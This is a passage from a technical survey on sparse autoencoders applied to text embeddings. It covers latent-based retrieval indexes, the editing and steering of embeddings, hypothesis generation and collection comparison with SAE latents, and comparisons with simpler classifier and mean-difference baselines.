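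| Method | MRR@10 | Average entries per passage | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 39 words | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE | 0.340 | 92 words | 2.60 GB |
| Latents, $k = 32$ | 0.343 | 23 latents | 0.57 GB |
| Latents, $k = 128$ | 0.368 | 65 latents | 1.27 GB |
| Original embeddings | 0.411 | 768 numbers | about 27 GB at 32 bits per number |

The smaller latent index matches SPLADE's accuracy at less than a quarter of the size, and needs about one twelfth of the computation to compare a query with a passage. The computation figure excludes embedding the query, a step BM25 does not need. The comparison uses an older version of SPLADE, because Park and colleagues excluded newer, more accurate versions that depend on additional training techniques. On a second set of queries, from a 2020 search competition, SPLADE was more accurate than either latent index.

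The weighting seems to matter as much as the latents. When Park and colleagues used the same SAE with $k = 32$ to reconstruct the embeddings and then searched the reconstructions in the ordinary way, MRR@10 was only 0.328. The index scored higher with the same latents, or slightly fewer. A search with reconstructed embeddings gives full weight to latents active on a large share of passages, while the index reduces their influence.

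Latents should help most when a query and its answer use different words. For example, one query asks about the "womb", while the correct passage has only "uterus". For 988 of 6,980 queries, BM25's first 1,000 results did not include the correct passage. On those 988 queries, SPLADE scored 0.106, the two latent indexes 0.124 and 0.143, and the original embeddings 0.185. The latents therefore keep only part of the embedding model's ability to match meanings. An index of latents is a reasonable choice for a large collection when memory is limited, but the original embeddings are better when accuracy matters most.

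### Editing an embedding

Editing changes one property of an embedding and leaves the rest alone. The early experiment with 31 million sentences used a model that can turn an embedding back into text, so the effect of an edit is visible in the new sentence. Its author tried three methods. The simplest adds a multiple of the latent's atom:

$$x' = x + \delta\, w_j$$

The second method is meant to give a cleaner edit. It sets the latent to a chosen value $v$ in the sparse code and keeps the original reconstruction error. By the intervention formula given earlier, this changes the embedding by $(v - f_j)\, w_j$. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, this method is therefore simple addition with the strength chosen differently. In the early experiment, its output stayed closer to the original wording, but that must come from the size of the edit or from chance in generating the text.

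Both methods can change more than the user intends when atoms overlap. Suppose the atoms for "government" and "economics" have an inner product of 0.3, and each latent's encoder weights equal its atom. Adding 2 units of government also adds 0.6 to the input of the economics latent. If that latent's threshold is 0.5, it now fires, and the edited text may discuss the economy. Overlaps between topics that often occur together cause few errors in ordinary texts, but they do cause errors in the unusual case where an edit strengthens one topic without the other.

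The third method starts from simple addition and then adjusts the embedding by gradient descent until the encoder returns the desired activations $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \|\mathrm{enc}(x') - t\|^2$$

In the example, the solution adds $2.2\,(w_{\text{gov}} - 0.3\,w_{\text{econ}})$, which raises the government latent's input by 2 and leaves the economics latent's input unchanged. This edit is only 5% longer than before, but with many overlapping latents, a solution may be much longer or may not exist.

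After hundreds of edits, the experiment's author had the impression that gradient search worked best for specific changes, such as adding a particular word or number. Simple addition seemed to work better for broad topics and styles, possibly because these edits should change related features together. The author did not compare the two methods systematically. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a similar search on their embeddings of scientific abstracts, it brought the activations closer to the target when they switched a latent on, but not when they switched one off.

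A successful search shows only that the SAE's encoder returns the right activations. Because the search optimises the encoder's output, it may exploit the encoder's mistakes and find an embedding unlike that of any real text. A better check is to decode the embedding into text and embed that text again, or to look at which documents are now closest to the embedding.

### Steering a search query

Most embedding models cannot turn an embedding back into text, so editing an embedding is mainly useful for changing search results. O'Neill and colleagues built a search tool for scientific papers that shows the query's strongest latents as sliders. For a query about measurable signatures of randomness in star formation, the second-strongest latent is labeled "Signature change in cosmology", an unrelated topic that shares the word "signature". It ranks just above "Star formation and related processes".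 A user can set the unrelated latent's slider to zero without guessing which word in the query activated it.

O'Neill and colleagues compared editing latents with rewording the query, using 50 real queries in astronomy and 50 in computer science. For each query, they switched off one random active latent and switched on an unrelated one, choosing only latents with very accurate labels. A language model then compared the top ten results before and after, and picked from five options the features that had become stronger or weaker. As a baseline, another language model reworded the query to make the same two changes.

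When the edited query embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, editing latents was about 20% more accurate than rewriting the query. It was also more accurate at other similarities. This is good evidence that the labels describe the effect of an edit, at least for the best-labelled latents. However, measuring the change to the query by cosine similarity favours edits that move the embedding directly, because a rewritten query has to be a real sentence, and new wording can shift its embedding in ways that don't matter to the user.

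The test also doesn't show whether the new results were useful, since people don't search for random pairs of topics. A simpler method, which needs no SAE, is to add the embedding of a short phrase, such as "newborn infants", to the query embedding. Comparing the two would show whether the learned atoms are better than directions taken directly from the embedding model.

O'Neill and colleagues also changed whole families of related latents at once. Weakening a family worked better than rewriting, but strengthening one did not, probably because removing a broad topic requires removing all its subtopics, while searching for more of it does not require every subtopic. To get fewer results about black holes, it therefore makes sense to weaken the whole family, which also guards against absorption.

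### Finding patterns in a collection

Search and editing start with a property the user already has in mind, but a dictionary can also suggest properties that nobody thought to look for. HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues (2025), searches for latents that predict an outcome, such as how many readers clicked on a headline. The label of each predictive latent then becomes a hypothesis about what causes the outcome. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAEs in this method as trained on text embeddings.

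About 410 of 8,192 unrelated latents would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance, so the researcher has to test the hypotheses on new texts.

The toolkit by Jiang and colleagues analyses activations from the language model Llama 3.3 70B rather than embeddings from an embedding model. An SAE with 65,536 latents processes every token, and the toolkit keeps each latent's highest activation anywhere in the document. The result is one long vector per document, which they call an SAE embedding. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution that averaging causes in long texts.

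Researchers can compare two collections of documents by counting how many in each activate a given latent. Jiang and colleagues did this and found that the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. Asking a language model to find differences directly used two to eight times as many tokens, and the differences it proposed were smaller, when verified, than those found with latents.

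A second use is to find properties that unexpectedly occur together. In one test, researchers hid ten artificial texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The latents revealed the combinations. A language model that read all the texts in ten random orders found them in only some of those orders.

The comparisons with ordinary embeddings are more mixed. When Jiang and colleagues grouped solutions to school mathematics problems, ordinary embeddings sorted them by content, such as money or distances. Using only the latents related to reasoning sorted them by style of explanation, which ordinary embeddings did not do even when instructed to. But the style groups were less distinct. Another language model, given descriptions of the groups, assigned solutions to the right one in only 55% to 75% of cases, compared with 94% and 98% for the two best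 content groups.

The latents were also good at finding texts by form rather than subject. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about such loops, while the latents returned a text that repeated itself. Across six collections, the latents usually matched or beat the embedding baselines, most clearly on chatbot texts like those used to train the SAE.

This result may not carry over to dictionaries trained on embeddings. If contrastive training has removed a property because it does not help to match texts, no dictionary can recover it from the embedding. Embeddings take much less compute to process than the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, so they are a sensible first choice for analysing subjects. Language-model activations are more promising for analysing tone, formatting and other aspects of form.

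Comparing collections also requires a shared dictionary. When O'Neill and colleagues compared their astronomy and computer science dictionaries, most latents in one had no close match in the other. Eight machine-learning topics from the astronomy dictionary had matches with an average cosine similarity of only 0.59. Some pairs with similarities above 0.95 had unrelated meanings, such as a latent for dark matter substructure and one for subgraphs. It is safer to train one dictionary on all the texts when comparing two fields, or one field at two times.

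### When the target is already known

If the user can name the property in advance and has labelled examples, simpler methods such as logistic regression on the embedding have an advantage. A ReLU latent separates texts by a flat boundary, and logistic regression fits the same kind of boundary directly to the property. With enough labelled texts, it should therefore be at least as accurate as the best single latent, and it can also use information that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

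A classifier that uses many latents might do better, but the evidence for this depends on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which SAE classifiers outperformed classifiers trained on the language model's activations at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE classifiers' apparent advantage shrank once the ordinary classifiers could also combine information from all tokens. Both studies used language models. A fair baseline is easier to set up for embedding models, because an embedding already combines the whole text in one vector.

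With only 20 labelled texts, choosing an existing latent might be more reliable than fitting 1,024 weights. But a regularised classifier can also work with few examples, so the two need to be compared in each case.

For editing, the corresponding baseline is the difference between two averages. To make a text more French, one subtracts the average embedding of English texts from that of French texts and adds the result to the text's embedding. Lamsiyah and colleagues report testing this idea on Llama 3.1 8B, with the aim of making the model answer relevantly in a chosen language. Directions computed from the original activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for directions computed from SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. The result still shows that a plain direction can work much better than one based on an SAE. The embedding studies above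 did not compare their edits with such a direction.

Whether a dictionary or a set of classifiers takes fewer language-model calls depends on how many properties the user cares about. Labeling and scoring 8,192 latents takes 57,000 calls. The same number of calls could label 1,000 texts for each of 57 known properties, and a classifier could then be trained for each property. For one property or a handful, classifiers need far fewer calls and are probably more accurate. A dictionary becomes worthwhile when many people will ask different questions about the same collection, when each search result needs a readable explanation, or when nobody can list the relevant properties in advance.

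Researchers can also combine the methods, using a dictionary to suggest a property and a direct test to confirm it. Jiang and colleagues did this with 10,000 examples used to train the language model Tulu 3. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred with a latent for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it most often, sometimes even when the problem was about programming.
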